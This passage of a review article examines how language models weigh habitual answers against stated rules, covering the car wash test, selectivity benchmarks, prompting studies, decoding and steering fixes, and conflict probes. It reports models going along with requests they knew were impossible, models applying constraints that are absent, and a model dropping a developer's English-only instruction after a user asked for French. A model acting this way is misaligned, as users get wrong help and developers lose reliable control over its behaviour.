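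The harmful patch is also a severe test. Activity from an item that defines "hot" as "cold" probably carries the meaning "cold". Patching it in would remove the information that "small" means "big", so the drop in support for "big" is unsurprising. As Wang acknowledges, a fairer test would take the activity from another item with the same right answer.

Even the successful patch may not work the way control would. Two of its three positions hold different words in the two prompts, and in three of the five models Wang applied it at layer 2 or 3, where the activity probably still reflects mostly the word itself. Patching there is close to replacing "small" with a neutral word, which removes the cue for the habit. Control would have to restrain a habit that the cue had already triggered.

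The patching was also done only on opposites, the one kind of redefinition in which habit strength did not predict interference. It therefore cannot explain why stronger habits caused more interference in the other three kinds.

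## Whether a known rule decides the answer or only shifts it

In Wang's experiment, a glossary that redefined "doctor" weakened the pull of "hospital" but did not remove it. In principle, a rule could instead determine the answer completely, however strong the habit was.

A question that spread across social media in February 2026 has become a popular test of this. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. But people usually walk such a short distance, and all four chatbots in the original post recommended walking.

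In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports a test by the AI company Opper in which 42 of the models wrongly chose walking over driving on a single try. Over ten tries each, five models were right every time and 33 were never right. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose driving.

A model can give the right answer for reasons unrelated to the car. Perplexity's Sonar first recommended driving, arguing that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-metre drive. In ten more tries, it made the same argument but recommended walking every time.

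### A gate or a weight

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways the need to bring the car could affect the answer. Under *gating*, this need decides the answer, and the model chooses driving at any distance. Under *weighing*, the need is one consideration, which the model adds to a preference for walking that weakens as the distance grows.

To compare the two, they score each question by how strongly the model prefers walking,

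s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

where d is the distance. A positive score favours walking. The control is a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. Gating predicts that the score for the car wash stays below zero at every distance, giving a flat curve. Weighing predicts

s_wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ

where δ is a negative constant, so the curve keeps its shape and moves down.

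The suppression view's formula, given earlier, already assumes weighing because it adds the help from control, *c*, to the other terms. A strong enough habit can therefore outweigh any fixed *c*, whereas a gate would block the habit regardless of its strength.

### Seven models at fourteen distances

Li and colleagues tested seven open models at distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, using several wordings. They started each reply with "Final:" and read off the probabilities of the two possible answers, without letting the models write anything. They also asked about driving to a petrol station to fill the tank and to a tyre shop to replace a flat tyre, which made 21 combinations of model and scenario.

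All 21 curves fell with distance instead of staying flat. Each was similar to the coffee-shop curve, with a correlation of at least 0.80. The table gives the results for the car wash.

| Model | Score for coffee at 10 m | Score for car wash at 10 m | Average shift | Shortest distance at which it chose driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
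| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Qwen3-4B had the largest shift, which divided the odds of walking by about 24,000. It still recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away, because its initial preference for walking was even stronger. GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to choose driving at that distance. Its shift divided the odds by only about 12, but that was enough because it barely favoured walking even for a coffee 10 metres away. But in Wunderlich's test, which asked for reasoning as well as an answer, GPT-OSS-120B was right only once in ten tries.

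The high correlations are weaker evidence for a constant shift than they look, because two curves that both fall with distance will correlate well even if one is much flatter. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the coffee shop and the car wash was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances, so the need to bring the car had a larger effect at 10 metres than on average. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-27B showed the same pattern. The results rule out a complete gate in these models, but some of them seem to do a little more than add a constant.

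Some of the shift may also be unrelated to the rule. Unlike the coffee question, the car wash question mentions a car, which might be enough to make "drive" more likely. When Li and colleagues changed only the goal in the car wash question, for example to buying a coffee, the models did not consistently move towards walking.

A rule that acts as a weight rather than a gate can still be strong enough to decide the answer. Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that could not provide the service, and the distance someone would have to carry a heavy purchase. The curves again had similar shapes with and without the constraint, but most of the six models tested made the right choice at every price or distance. Weighing causes errors only where the habit is stronger than the rule.

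Weighing also does not mean that a model lacks cognitive control. The two-pathway Stroop network works by adding weights too, so a strong enough word would determine its answer as well. Li and colleagues did not run the distance test on people, whose answers might also change gradually. Their results describe how answers depend on the question, not the computation inside the models. Still, they are evidence against a controller in these seven models that gives the rule absolute priority.

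### Following a rule or avoiding the obvious answer

The distance test requires exact probabilities, which companies often do not provide for closed models. Li and colleagues therefore also built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of scenarios. In one version of each scenario, a hidden constraint rules out the obvious choice, and in the other, a small edit removes the constraint. In one pair, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. Five people judged each version, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four agreed on the right choice for each version.

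For each model, they measured how often it chose the option that the constraint calls for, such as driving. *Selectivity* is the difference between the two versions:

S = p_A − p_R

Here p_A is the share of such choices when the constraint applies, and p_R is the share after the edit removes it. A model that follows the constraint whenever it applies, and never otherwise, scores 1, while one that always chooses driving scores 0, even though it would get every car wash question right.

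Claude Opus 4.6 always chose the constrained option when the constraint applied, but also chose it 18% of the time when the constraint did not apply. Its selectivity is therefore 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82. The table shows some of the other results, with small mismatches due to rounding.

| | Constraint applies (p_A) | Constraint removed (p_R) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
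| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The ten models applied absent constraints in 12% to 39% of trials, compared with 10% for the human raters. The human figure somewhat understates human error because the researchers used the same ratings to choose which pairs to keep. Every model made this error more often than it missed a real constraint, so all of them score too high on a test that includes only real constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on such a test and fourth on selectivity.

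Judged by its most frequent answer to each question, Claude Opus 4.6 got both versions right in 81 scenarios. In the other 19, it chose the constrained option in both versions. Testing only the constrained versions would have suggested that it controlled the habit perfectly, even though its choice in those 19 scenarios did not depend on the constraint. Similarly, a model that had learned to always reject the obvious answer, "the mother", would solve the altered surgeon riddle but fail the original.

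However, selectivity doesn't show whether the rule decides the answer or only shifts it. At 10 metres, GPT-OSS-120B favoured walking to the coffee shop and driving to the car wash, which is perfectly selective, yet its answers still depended on distance. Comparing two versions of a question can show that the rule matters, but testing whether the habit still matters requires varying the habit's strength.

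### Constraints that models miss or ignore

The car wash type of constraint, where an object has to be at the destination, remained the hardest. On average, the ten models satisfied it in 73% of trials, compared with 92% to 100% for the other types. GPT-5.4 did so in only 47%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no errors on it. In one scenario, someone asks whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on their car, and the models chose driving 46% of the time on average.

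A broader test by Li and colleagues again linked errors to the strength of the habit. Across 19 scenarios, each in three versions, 14 models averaged 70% accuracy with a strong cue towards the wrong answer, 76% with a medium one and 84% with a weak one.

Stating the constraint helped the models that tended to miss it. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80% to 97% when the question included a clause with the constraint, for example that the couch was too heavy to carry. An irrelevant clause of similar length made almost no difference. The result fits both the recall view and the suppression view, since the clause could either make the model recall the constraint or give more weight to a constraint that was already active.

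Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, looked for cases where the model had noticed that a request's premise was impossible. They wrote 1,145 requests with impossible premises, such as refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station, and added numbers to encourage calculation. GLM-5.1 pointed out the problem and refused in 27% of cases, but recognised the problem and complied anyway in 44%. The figures for Claude Opus 4.7 were 55% and 14%.

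The researchers then took such cases from four models and asked about the relevant fact without the original task, and more than 90% of the answers were right. Lack of knowledge therefore explains few of these failures. Failed recall does not explain them either, since the models had recognised the problem in their original replies. They may have gone ahead because they are trained to do as asked, as with the false claims inside routine tasks. The percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that had already caused a strong model to fail.

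### Prompts that fix the car wash question

If models have the relevant knowledge, a better prompt might get them to use it. Jo's *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the car wash question 20 times under each of several prompts. Given only the question, the model never chose driving. Telling it that the user was at home with the car in the driveway raised its score to 30%. A prompt that made it set out the situation, task, action and result, in that order, raised the score to 85%.

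The "task" step seems to have made the difference. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and in terms of the person in all three wrong ones. Once the model has written that the car must get there, every later token can draw on that text, much as the visitor to England relies on a reminder. But the model chose its own description, so a run already likely to answer "drive" may have produced the better description, rather than the description leading to "drive".

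The improvement did not hold in a more realistic setting. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got 100 out of 100 right with the short structured prompt. When the same four steps were part of a prompt of more than 60 lines for an interview-coaching product, the model scored 0% with one user profile and 30% with another.

Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before it reasons. In one reply, the model began with "Short answer: Walk", worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there and ended by recommending driving. But that reply came from a separate manual test and was not typical. In the main experiment, the model mentioned the constraint in none of the 20 replies with the first profile and in seven of the 20 with the second, so it usually never reached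 the right reasoning, rather than reaching it too late. The long prompt also told the model to play a job candidate, among other things, so the order of answer and reasoning is only one possible cause. And since Jo did not give Sonnet 4.6 the bare question, it is unclear how much of its perfect score came from the structure.

The structured prompt also failed in a third study, *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), where a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, recommended walking in every run with that prompt. Across all the prompts, the model recommended walking in 85% to 100% of sampled runs, whether or not it could think first. A first version of the experiment had suggested that thinking helped, but many of the apparent improvements were replies that hit a length limit before giving an answer.

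Jo also used a second model, trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity, to guess what Qwen was about to recommend. Just before the recommendation, the second model guessed "walk" in 10 of the 16 runs that ended in walking and in 5 of the 6 that ended in driving. On unrelated texts, it guessed "walk" 17% of the time. This would fit with walking being the dominant response even when later reasoning overrode it. But the sample is tiny, and unrelated texts such as recipes are a poor comparison for a discussion of whether to walk.

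Other informal tests suggest that thinking can help some models. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, chorrocks tried each model once in ordinary chat services in May 2026. In OpenAI's own service, every GPT model recommended walking with thinking off, and all but GPT-5.4 recommended driving with it on.

### The same prompts without the constraint

None of these prompting experiments included a version of the question in which walking was right, so a prompt that only made a model more inclined to choose driving would look like a success. Suppose a prompt raises the share of "drive" answers from 60% to 90% when the car has to be there, and from 10% to 40% when it does not. Accuracy on the first version rises by 30 points, but selectivity, the difference between the two shares, stays at 0.50.

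Li and colleagues tested three prompts on four models, using both versions of their 100 scenarios. They asked the models to think step by step, to list the conditions needed to achieve the goal, or to break the goal into steps or resources. Only one of the 12 prompt-model combinations produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, and it was small. In a fourth prompt, they asked the models to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was unavailable. The table shows some of the changes.

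| Model and prompt | Change in p_A | Change in p_R | Change in selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, break down the goal | +0.033 | −0.009 | +0.041 |
| GPT-5.4, list the conditions | +0.004 | +0.049 | −0.044 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, break down the goal | −0.054 | +0.002 | −0.056 |
| DeepSeek R1, imagine the resource unavailable | −0.003 | +0.308 | −0.311 |

The last prompt did the most harm. It made DeepSeek R1 far more likely to act on a constraint that did not exist, but hardly changed its answers to the versions with a real constraint. A test using only those versions would have missed the harm.

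Some gains from prompting may still be real. Three of the four models already respected more than 90% of real constraints, which left little room to improve. On the broader test, whose pairs are less closely matched, listing the conditions raised the share of questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly in all ten tries from 72% to 82% with the constraint and from 59% to 71% without it. A general bias towards caution cannot explain improvement in both cases. The same prompt raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score by 7 points but lowered its score on questions with a real constraint from 67% to 57%.

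Automatic grading can introduce the same bias. When GPT-5.4 graded answers using notes that described the constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong in the versions with the constraint removed. Without those notes, its verdicts matched the answer key in all 480 cases.

Wu and colleagues' prompts need the same check. Telling models to verify first that a task was feasible made them refuse many more impossible requests, but the researchers did not report how often the models then refused possible ones. A simple check for Jo's structured prompt would be to change the question so that the person is going to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that reasons from the goal should go back to recommending walking, while a model that the prompt has only biased toward driving would still recommend driving.

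## Fixes that change the balance between right and wrong answers

Researchers have also changed the balance directly instead of through a prompt, by making the wrong answer less likely, making the right one more likely or weakening the cue that triggers the habit. All three are hard to use in practice because a useful fix has to detect the habit without being given the right answer. Someone who already knew that "Pacific Ocean" was wrong could block it, but they wouldn't need to ask the question. A fix also does harm whenever the habit was right.

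### Subtracting what the model would have said anyway

*Context-aware decoding* finds the habit by running the model twice, once with the information that should settle the question and once without it. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, combined the two sets of logits as follows:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with context − α × logit without context

Here α is the strength of the adjustment, and 0 leaves the model unchanged. This example uses the glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", with invented logits and an α of 0.5.

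| | With the definition | Without it | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| "forest" (right) | 4 | 0 | 1.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 0 = 6 |
| "hospital" (habitual) | 5 | 5 | 1.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 5 |
| Probability of "forest" | 27% | 0.7% | 73% |

The definition moves "forest" from 5 points behind "hospital" to 1 point behind, a gain of 4. The formula adds α times that gain, here 2, which puts "forest" 1 point ahead. Any α above 0.25 would have been enough. But if the definition had made no difference to that gap, no value of α would have helped, so the method works only when the deciding information already has some influence.

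The method exaggerates whatever effect the context had. In this example it boosts "forest", which rises from 4 to 6, while "hospital" stays at 5. Shi and colleagues describe the method as reducing the weight of prior knowledge, which sounds more like suppression. The same formula would have suppressed "hospital" if the definition had lowered it, because it would have lowered it further.

In one of their tests, MemoTrap, models must give a familiar saying an unfamiliar ending, such as completing "Better late than" with "early". With an α of 1, LLaMA-30B's accuracy rose from 26% to 51%. The 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which is tuned to follow instructions, improved from 82% to 89%. In another test, NQ-Swap, the researchers gave models a document in which a different name replaced the true answer, and counted the new name as right. LLaMA-30B's score rose from 10% to 38%. Among OPT models with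 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the gains on both tests grew with size, which would make sense if larger models favor memorized answers more strongly.

The method needs a prompt that triggers the habit but leaves out the information that should overrule it. For the altered riddle, someone who knew which statement mattered could delete the one saying that the surgeon is the boy's father. A closed-book question, one the model has to answer from memory, has no such part to delete. In the Java Trench question, the words that trigger "Pacific" are the same ones that should trigger "Indian". Someone could instead remove the text around the question, but subtracting that plain version would push Mistral-7B further towards "Pacific", because the model answered correctly in the plain quiz format and wrongly after the instruction to be accurate.

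DoLa, which Yung-Sung Chuang and others introduced in 2023, subtracts an earlier layer's output from the last layer's, so it doesn't need a second prompt. The method relies on factual knowledge emerging late in the network. If late layers instead replace a right answer with a wrong one, as they did when models counted letters, the subtraction would favour the error.

DoLa also did poorly in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (Zhao, Devoto and colleagues, 2024), which tested it on conflicts between a model's memory and a document. With Gemma 2 9B on NQ-Swap, the share of answers that matched the document fell from 46% to 16%, and the share that matched the model's memory fell from 26% to 21%. This was a hard test for DoLa because it has no way to choose between the two sources.

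### When the habit was right

On MemoTrap and NQ-Swap, a model scores higher when it abandons its habitual answer. In *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) also tested cases where the model should keep that answer. They first asked each model three versions of every question to find out which facts it knew, then supplied a passage containing a right or wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of replies that exactly matched the true answer, with α again at 1. The adaptive method is their own.

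| Model | Method | Memory wrong, passage right | Memory right, passage wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary | 59.5 | 4.5 | 64.8 |
| | Context-aware | 21.8 | 0.8 | 21.3 |
| | Adaptive | 75.0 | 33.3 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary | 89.5 | 1.0 | 86.0 |
| | Context-aware | 25.8 | 0.3 | 36.3 |
| | Adaptive | 85.8 | 15.8 | 88.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Ordinary | 86.5 | 1.8 | 93.8 |
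| | Context-aware | 66.0 | 0.5 | 72.5 |
| | Adaptive | 84.3 | 17.0 | 93.8 |

Context-aware decoding made already bad results slightly worse when the passage was wrong, as expected. The large losses when memory and passage agreed are more surprising. Some of these losses occurred because answers ran too long or were cut short. Llama 3 often kept copying from the passage after giving the right answer, while Qwen tended to stop too soon, so that "Alexander Fleming" became "Alexander". Qwen's score on a more lenient measure based on shared words still fell from 91 to 56, so strict marking does not explain the whole loss.

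The method hurt results even in the first column, the case it was designed for. These models already followed the right passage most of the time, so there was little left to correct. Amplification helps only when the passage moves the answer in the right direction but not far enough. The older models that Shi and colleagues tested ignored their documents much more often, which probably explains their large gains. Even among them, FLAN-T5 lost 1.5 to 3 points on ordinary questions with unaltered documents, although the other models improved.

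The adaptive method compares the model's highest probability with and without the passage. If the passage makes the model more confident, the method amplifies the passage's effect. Otherwise, it moves the answer back towards the model's memory. It recovered 16% to 33% of the cases where memory was right and the passage was wrong, and mostly avoided the losses in other cases.

For confident errors, however, this rule can favour the wrong answer, because a strong habit makes the model confident without the context. In the "forest" example, the highest probability is 99% without the definition and 73% with it, so the method would move back towards memory and cut the probability of "forest" from 27% to about 18%.

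Both methods also need the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and they require a second run of the model. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) reports that context-aware decoding takes twice as much computation as ordinary generation.

### Turning down the competing heads

Another approach weakens the attention heads that supply the unwanted answer. When Yu and colleagues reversed the effect of one memory head, the model usually gave the city named in the prompt. Since every prompt named the wrong capital, the intervention mostly replaced true answers with false ones. It would be a fix only if the prompt contained a correction, but a fixed setting promotes the prompt's answer whether it is right or wrong.

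Jin and colleagues removed heads instead of rescaling them, and could push models toward either memorized answers or answers from the context. They chose the heads using a form of activation patching that isolates each head's influence. Removing heads found with questions about capitals also worked for questions about official languages and for longer passages. In ordinary question answering, removing memory heads made models follow retrieved documents more closely.

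This is better evidence of generality than Yu and colleagues had, because their intervention failed on a wider set of facts. But someone still has to decide in advance which heads to remove. A model that answers from memory 94% of the time after its context heads are removed would presumably ignore most true corrections as well as false ones. Neither method suits the Java Trench question, because both answers come from memory and weakening memory heads could lower both.

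### Removing one signal and adding another

Zhao and colleagues tried to control the choice of source more precisely with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. They collected prompts in which a document contradicted the model's memory, and sorted them by which source the model had followed. They then looked for the features that best predicted this choice. To steer a new answer towards memory, they changed the residual stream at the end of the prompt:

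h′ = h + α × (memory features added − document features removed)

Here h is the original activity and α is the strength of the edit. The method never removes more of a feature than is present, and adds a feature only up to its usual level. Swapping the two sets steers the model towards the document. The table shows the share of answers on NQ-Swap that matched the intended source.

| Model | Method | Wanted memory | Wanted the document |
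|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | No steering | 27% | 43% |
| | Context-aware decoding | 34% | 66% |
| | Steering with features | 48% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | No steering | 26% | 46% |
| | Context-aware decoding | 41% | 63% |
| | Steering with features | 44% | 74% |

The researchers also tried each half of the edit alone. Removing the unwanted features reduced accuracy to zero for both sources, and adding the wanted features gave worse results than no steering. Removal worked only when combined with addition, which agrees with the evidence from redefined words that lowering the rival answer is not enough.

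But these features represent a choice between sources rather than support for a particular answer, so they resemble the task units in the Stroop network. Switching off one task unit without switching on the other leaves both pathways only weakly active. The zero may also have occurred because the removal damaged the model by pushing it into a state it never normally reaches, in which case a gentler removal might have worked.

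To check for side effects, Zhao and colleagues steered models towards the source the models would have used anyway. This changed few answers, whereas context-aware decoding made models lose many of the answers they had given from memory. The check does not cover steering towards the wrong source, which would produce a wrong answer if it succeeded. They suggest that a second model could help judge which source to trust. Their tests covered only short factual questions, and the method requires a sparse autoencoder trained for the model being steered.

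Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, used similar features to predict when a model's output would contain hallucinations. *Why AI Models Hallucinate and How to Fix Them*, an article from Mila, the Quebec institute where most of the researchers work, reports that suppressing "culprit" features in the middle layers reduced false content, but it gives no figures. The researchers studied models given degraded or meaningless input, which encourages them to make things up. A model that has the right answer but gives a wrong one may need a different fix.

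More recent work has improved this kind of steering. *CorrSteer* (2025) selects features by how they correlate with good results during text generation, because earlier methods had been limited to narrow uses such as reducing bias. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) found that if researchers label the features using existing datasets, steering works much better than an earlier comparison had suggested. On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, it still performed worse than prompting the model.

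### Catching errors that the model is sure of

Inference-time intervention, which Kenneth Li and others introduced in 2023, shifts the activity of a few dozen attention heads towards that seen with true answers. Simhi and colleagues used a version of it in their steering test, but did not separate confident errors from hesitant ones. The test also covered only errors, so it does not show how many right answers the same steering would turn wrong.

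For the certain errors they introduced a separate measure, the *CM-Score* (for "certainty misalignment"):

CM-Score = certain errors despite knowledge that a method catches / all such errors

The strict definition counts an error as certain only if all three measures of certainty agree, while the broader one requires only a single measure. The study compared prompts that encourage the model to be truthful or reflect on its answer, methods that look for signs of uncertainty in generated answers, and a probe that reads the residual stream at layer 15. Averaged over six models, the probe did best on errors made with certainty and prompting did worst. The uncertainty-based methods came in between, as they look for doubt, which the model does not show in these cases.

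Simhi and colleagues then trained a probe on data in which 65% of the examples were certain errors, far more than would occur naturally. It beat the existing methods by only 1% to 5%. The probe withholds answers it classifies as wrong, but it does not change the balance between right and wrong answers. A user who asked about the Java Trench would not see "Pacific Ocean", but would not get "Indian Ocean" either, even though the model can produce it.

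The CM-Score also doesn't count false alarms, so a method that withheld every answer would get a perfect score. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions whose answers it knows and makes 50 errors, 10 of them certain, which is close to Mistral-7B's rate on TriviaQA. A hypothetical probe that caught 70% of the certain errors and flagged 10% of the right answers would stop 7 certain errors and withhold 95 right answers. The score therefore has to be read alongside accuracy on right answers, which Simhi and colleagues also report. Their ordinary probe was fairly consistent across the measures.

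### Weakening the words that trigger a response

If a word in the prompt triggers the habit, weakening that word's influence might let the model give the right answer, and nobody would need to identify the wrong one. Jiang, Lei and colleagues tested a method of this kind on four open models from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3 families in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026). They had noticed that apparently irrelevant words can change what a model writes. In one example, deleting "and" cut the probability of "complete" as the next word from 14.4% to 8.5%, so "significant" took its place. When asked, the model said that deleting "and" would change nothing.

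The method has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and answer.
2. The method deletes each word of the prompt in turn and measures how much the average log-probability of that response changes.
3. Starting with the most influential word, it asks the model whether the response depends on the word, and stops at the first "no".
4. It sets the stored information that attention would read from that word to zero, and the model answers again.

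Average accuracy over five benchmarks rose by 3.9 points in the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 4B, and by 1.1 to 1.5 points in the other three. The largest gain was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the table shows how much the choice of word mattered on that benchmark.

| Word suppressed | Qwen 3.5 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 86.5% |
| A random candidate | 73.5% | 84.2% |
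| The most influential word | 44.2% | 67.9% |
| The most influential word that the model calls necessary | 71.7% | 82.0% |
| The most influential word that the model calls irrelevant | 81.2% | 87.8% |

Suppressing the most influential word without checking its relevance made the answers much worse, probably because that word was often a number the problem required. The method therefore depends heavily on the model's judgement of relevance, though the researchers told the model that common function words are almost always filler. When they repeated the test with random sampling on 300 problems, Qwen 3.5 4B's gain on GSM8K was 5.5 points instead of 8.9.

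The method probably does not weaken habits like the one in the altered riddle. It mostly suppressed connectives, pronouns, determiners and negations. A model would probably label "surgeon" as relevant to the riddle and "50 metres" as relevant to the car wash question, so the method would leave both cues in place. On TruthfulQA, the benchmark that targets common misconceptions, it raised scores by only 0.1 to 0.7 points. A variant that could also suppress words in the model's own reasoning raised Gemma 3 12B's score on that benchmark from 57.5% to 61.3%, so some of the misleading cues may arise after the model starts generating text.

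The method can also make right answers wrong. On GSM8K, it changed the final answer on 23% of the questions where it intervened, and corrections exceeded new errors by 8.9 points, so up to about 7% of those questions could have gone from right to wrong. Suppressing a negation, for example, could reverse the meaning of a question. The procedure also takes two to three times as long as answering once.

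### Replacing a ban with a positive target

An instruction meant to suppress a response can also cue it, since banning a word sometimes makes the model more likely to use it. Stating what to do instead would avoid naming the unwanted response.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in a different setting. To produce training material, developers sometimes show a model a question and its answer and have it write the reasoning that connects them. The model then tends to justify the answer instead of working it out. An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to reveal the answer until the end.

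Peng and colleagues measured how much the visible answer guided each step by comparing the model's uncertainty with and without it:

dependence = average of (H without the answer − H with the answer)

H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when many tokens are plausible. If seeing the answer makes every next token much easier to predict, the answer influences the text even where none of its words appear.

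In their positive alternative, the model first writes a skeleton, which is a list of steps with labels such as "planning" and "inference". Each step has a short description that omits results, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes the full reasoning from the skeleton. The first two columns below are rescaled, and lower is better. The last column gives the score on MultiChallenge, a test of multi-turn conversations, for a Qwen3-8B model trained on the resulting texts.

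| Instruction | Overlap with the answer's words | Dependence on the answer | Trained model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 41.9 | 47.5 | 38.2 |
| Hide the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 35.5 |
| Hide the answer, stronger wording | 40.5 | 52.7 | 33.0 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 39.4 |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the visible overlap but made the text depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to the white-bear effect, because a model that has to avoid an answer must keep track of it. The skeleton reduced both the overlap and the dependence. On another benchmark, ArenaHard, the instructions to hide the answer raised the trained model's score from 50.8 to at most 52.8, while the skeleton raised it to 56.3.

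The result supports positive targets only indirectly, because the visible answer was a good reference answer rather than a wrong habit, and the skeleton adds a planning stage as well as changing the wording. Training on texts written from skeletons also still lowered the model's score. Qwen3-8B scored 70% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition before this training, 33% after training on unrestricted texts and 40% after training on texts written from skeletons.

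For the altered riddle, one could compare the instruction "ignore the usual solution" with "work out the relationship from the facts in the text". In principle, the second has a clear advantage because it also suits the original riddle, where ignoring the usual solution would produce an error. It is less certain to work in practice. Li and colleagues gave models another positive target by asking them to list the conditions needed to achieve a goal, but the models rarely became better at telling real constraints from absent ones.

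## Fixes that detect conflict and call for more reasoning

Decoding and steering methods usually act on every question, including those where the model's habitual answer is right. Conflict-monitoring theory suggests measuring the conflict between possible answers and having the model think for longer only when conflict is high. This would also save computation. If thinking adds 20 times the computation of a short answer and the monitor triggers it on 10% of questions, the average question takes three times the computation of a short answer, compared with 21 times if the model thinks about every question.

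The simplest monitor would measure conflict by multiplying the output probabilities of the two leading answers. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45, the product is 0.225, close to the maximum of 0.25. If it gives a wrong answer 0.95 and the right one 0.04, the product is 0.038. A monitor that triggered more reasoning when the product exceeded 0.1 would flag the first case but miss the confident error in the second. Lowering the threshold would not separate confident errors from confident right answers, because a right answer at 0.95 with a rival at 0.04 also scores 0.038.

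A monitor for confident errors therefore has to compare answers across prompts or read the model's internal activity. In an invented example, a model gives "Indian Ocean" 0.90 and "Pacific Ocean" 0.06 in a plain quiz format, but 0.04 and 0.95 after an instruction to be accurate. If conflict is measured as the product of the two probabilities, it is only about 0.05 for the first prompt and 0.04 for the second, but about 0.24 when the probabilities are averaged across prompts. The comparison helps only if one of the prompts weakens the dominant wrong answer. In Simhi and colleagues' experiments, high-certainty errors often occurred on the same questions under different ordinary-looking prompts, and a monitor that compared only those prompts would miss them.

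### Conflict that a probe can detect

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of conflict inside models. They assembled 5,781 sets of passages that disagree, for instance because one contains false information or because a fact changed over time. They then trained a probe at each layer of Llama 3.1 8B to tell conflicting inputs from consistent ones. For most of the six kinds of conflict, the probe's AUC exceeded 0.85 in the middle or late layers, meaning that it scored a conflicting input higher than a consistent one more than 85% of the time.

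Yet the same model found the right answer in only 19.5% of the conflicts over time, 24.8% of those involving faulty inferences and 27.5% of those involving misinformation. Probes can evidently detect a conflict in a model's activity even when the model doesn't resolve it. However, the probes may have responded partly to GPT-5's writing style, because GPT-5 generated conflicting evidence or timestamps for about 30% of the samples.

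An AUC of 0.85 is also less useful to a monitor than it sounds. If the scores for consistent and conflicting inputs followed bell curves of the same width, a threshold that gave a false alarm on 10% of consistent inputs would catch only about 57% of conflicts.

The models failed partly because they relied too heavily on whichever passage came first. When Llama summarised an average of about three passages about different things with the same name, the first accounted for 69% of the passages' influence. Yang and colleagues countered this by steering the model towards the average of its activity when it read each passage alone. Llama's accuracy on temporal conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, but the larger GPT-OSS-20B improved only from 63.2% to 64.1%. The researchers steered every input in the same direction, so the method did not depend on detecting a conflict.

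These conflicts were all between passages in the prompt. The Java Trench question contains no such passages, so a probe would have to detect a conflict between two of the model's memories.

### Asking the model about conflicting instructions

A monitor can also detect conflict by asking the model whether its instructions contradict each other. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) studied conversations in which a user's request contradicts a developer's instruction, which should take priority. In one test, the developer told Gemma 4 31B to respond only in English, and the user later asked it to rewrite its last response in French. With one unrelated exchange between the two instructions, the model kept to English 62% of the time, and with eight it never did. But when the researchers asked the same model whether the latest message conflicted with an earlier instruction,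 it almost always answered correctly, even in the longer conversations.

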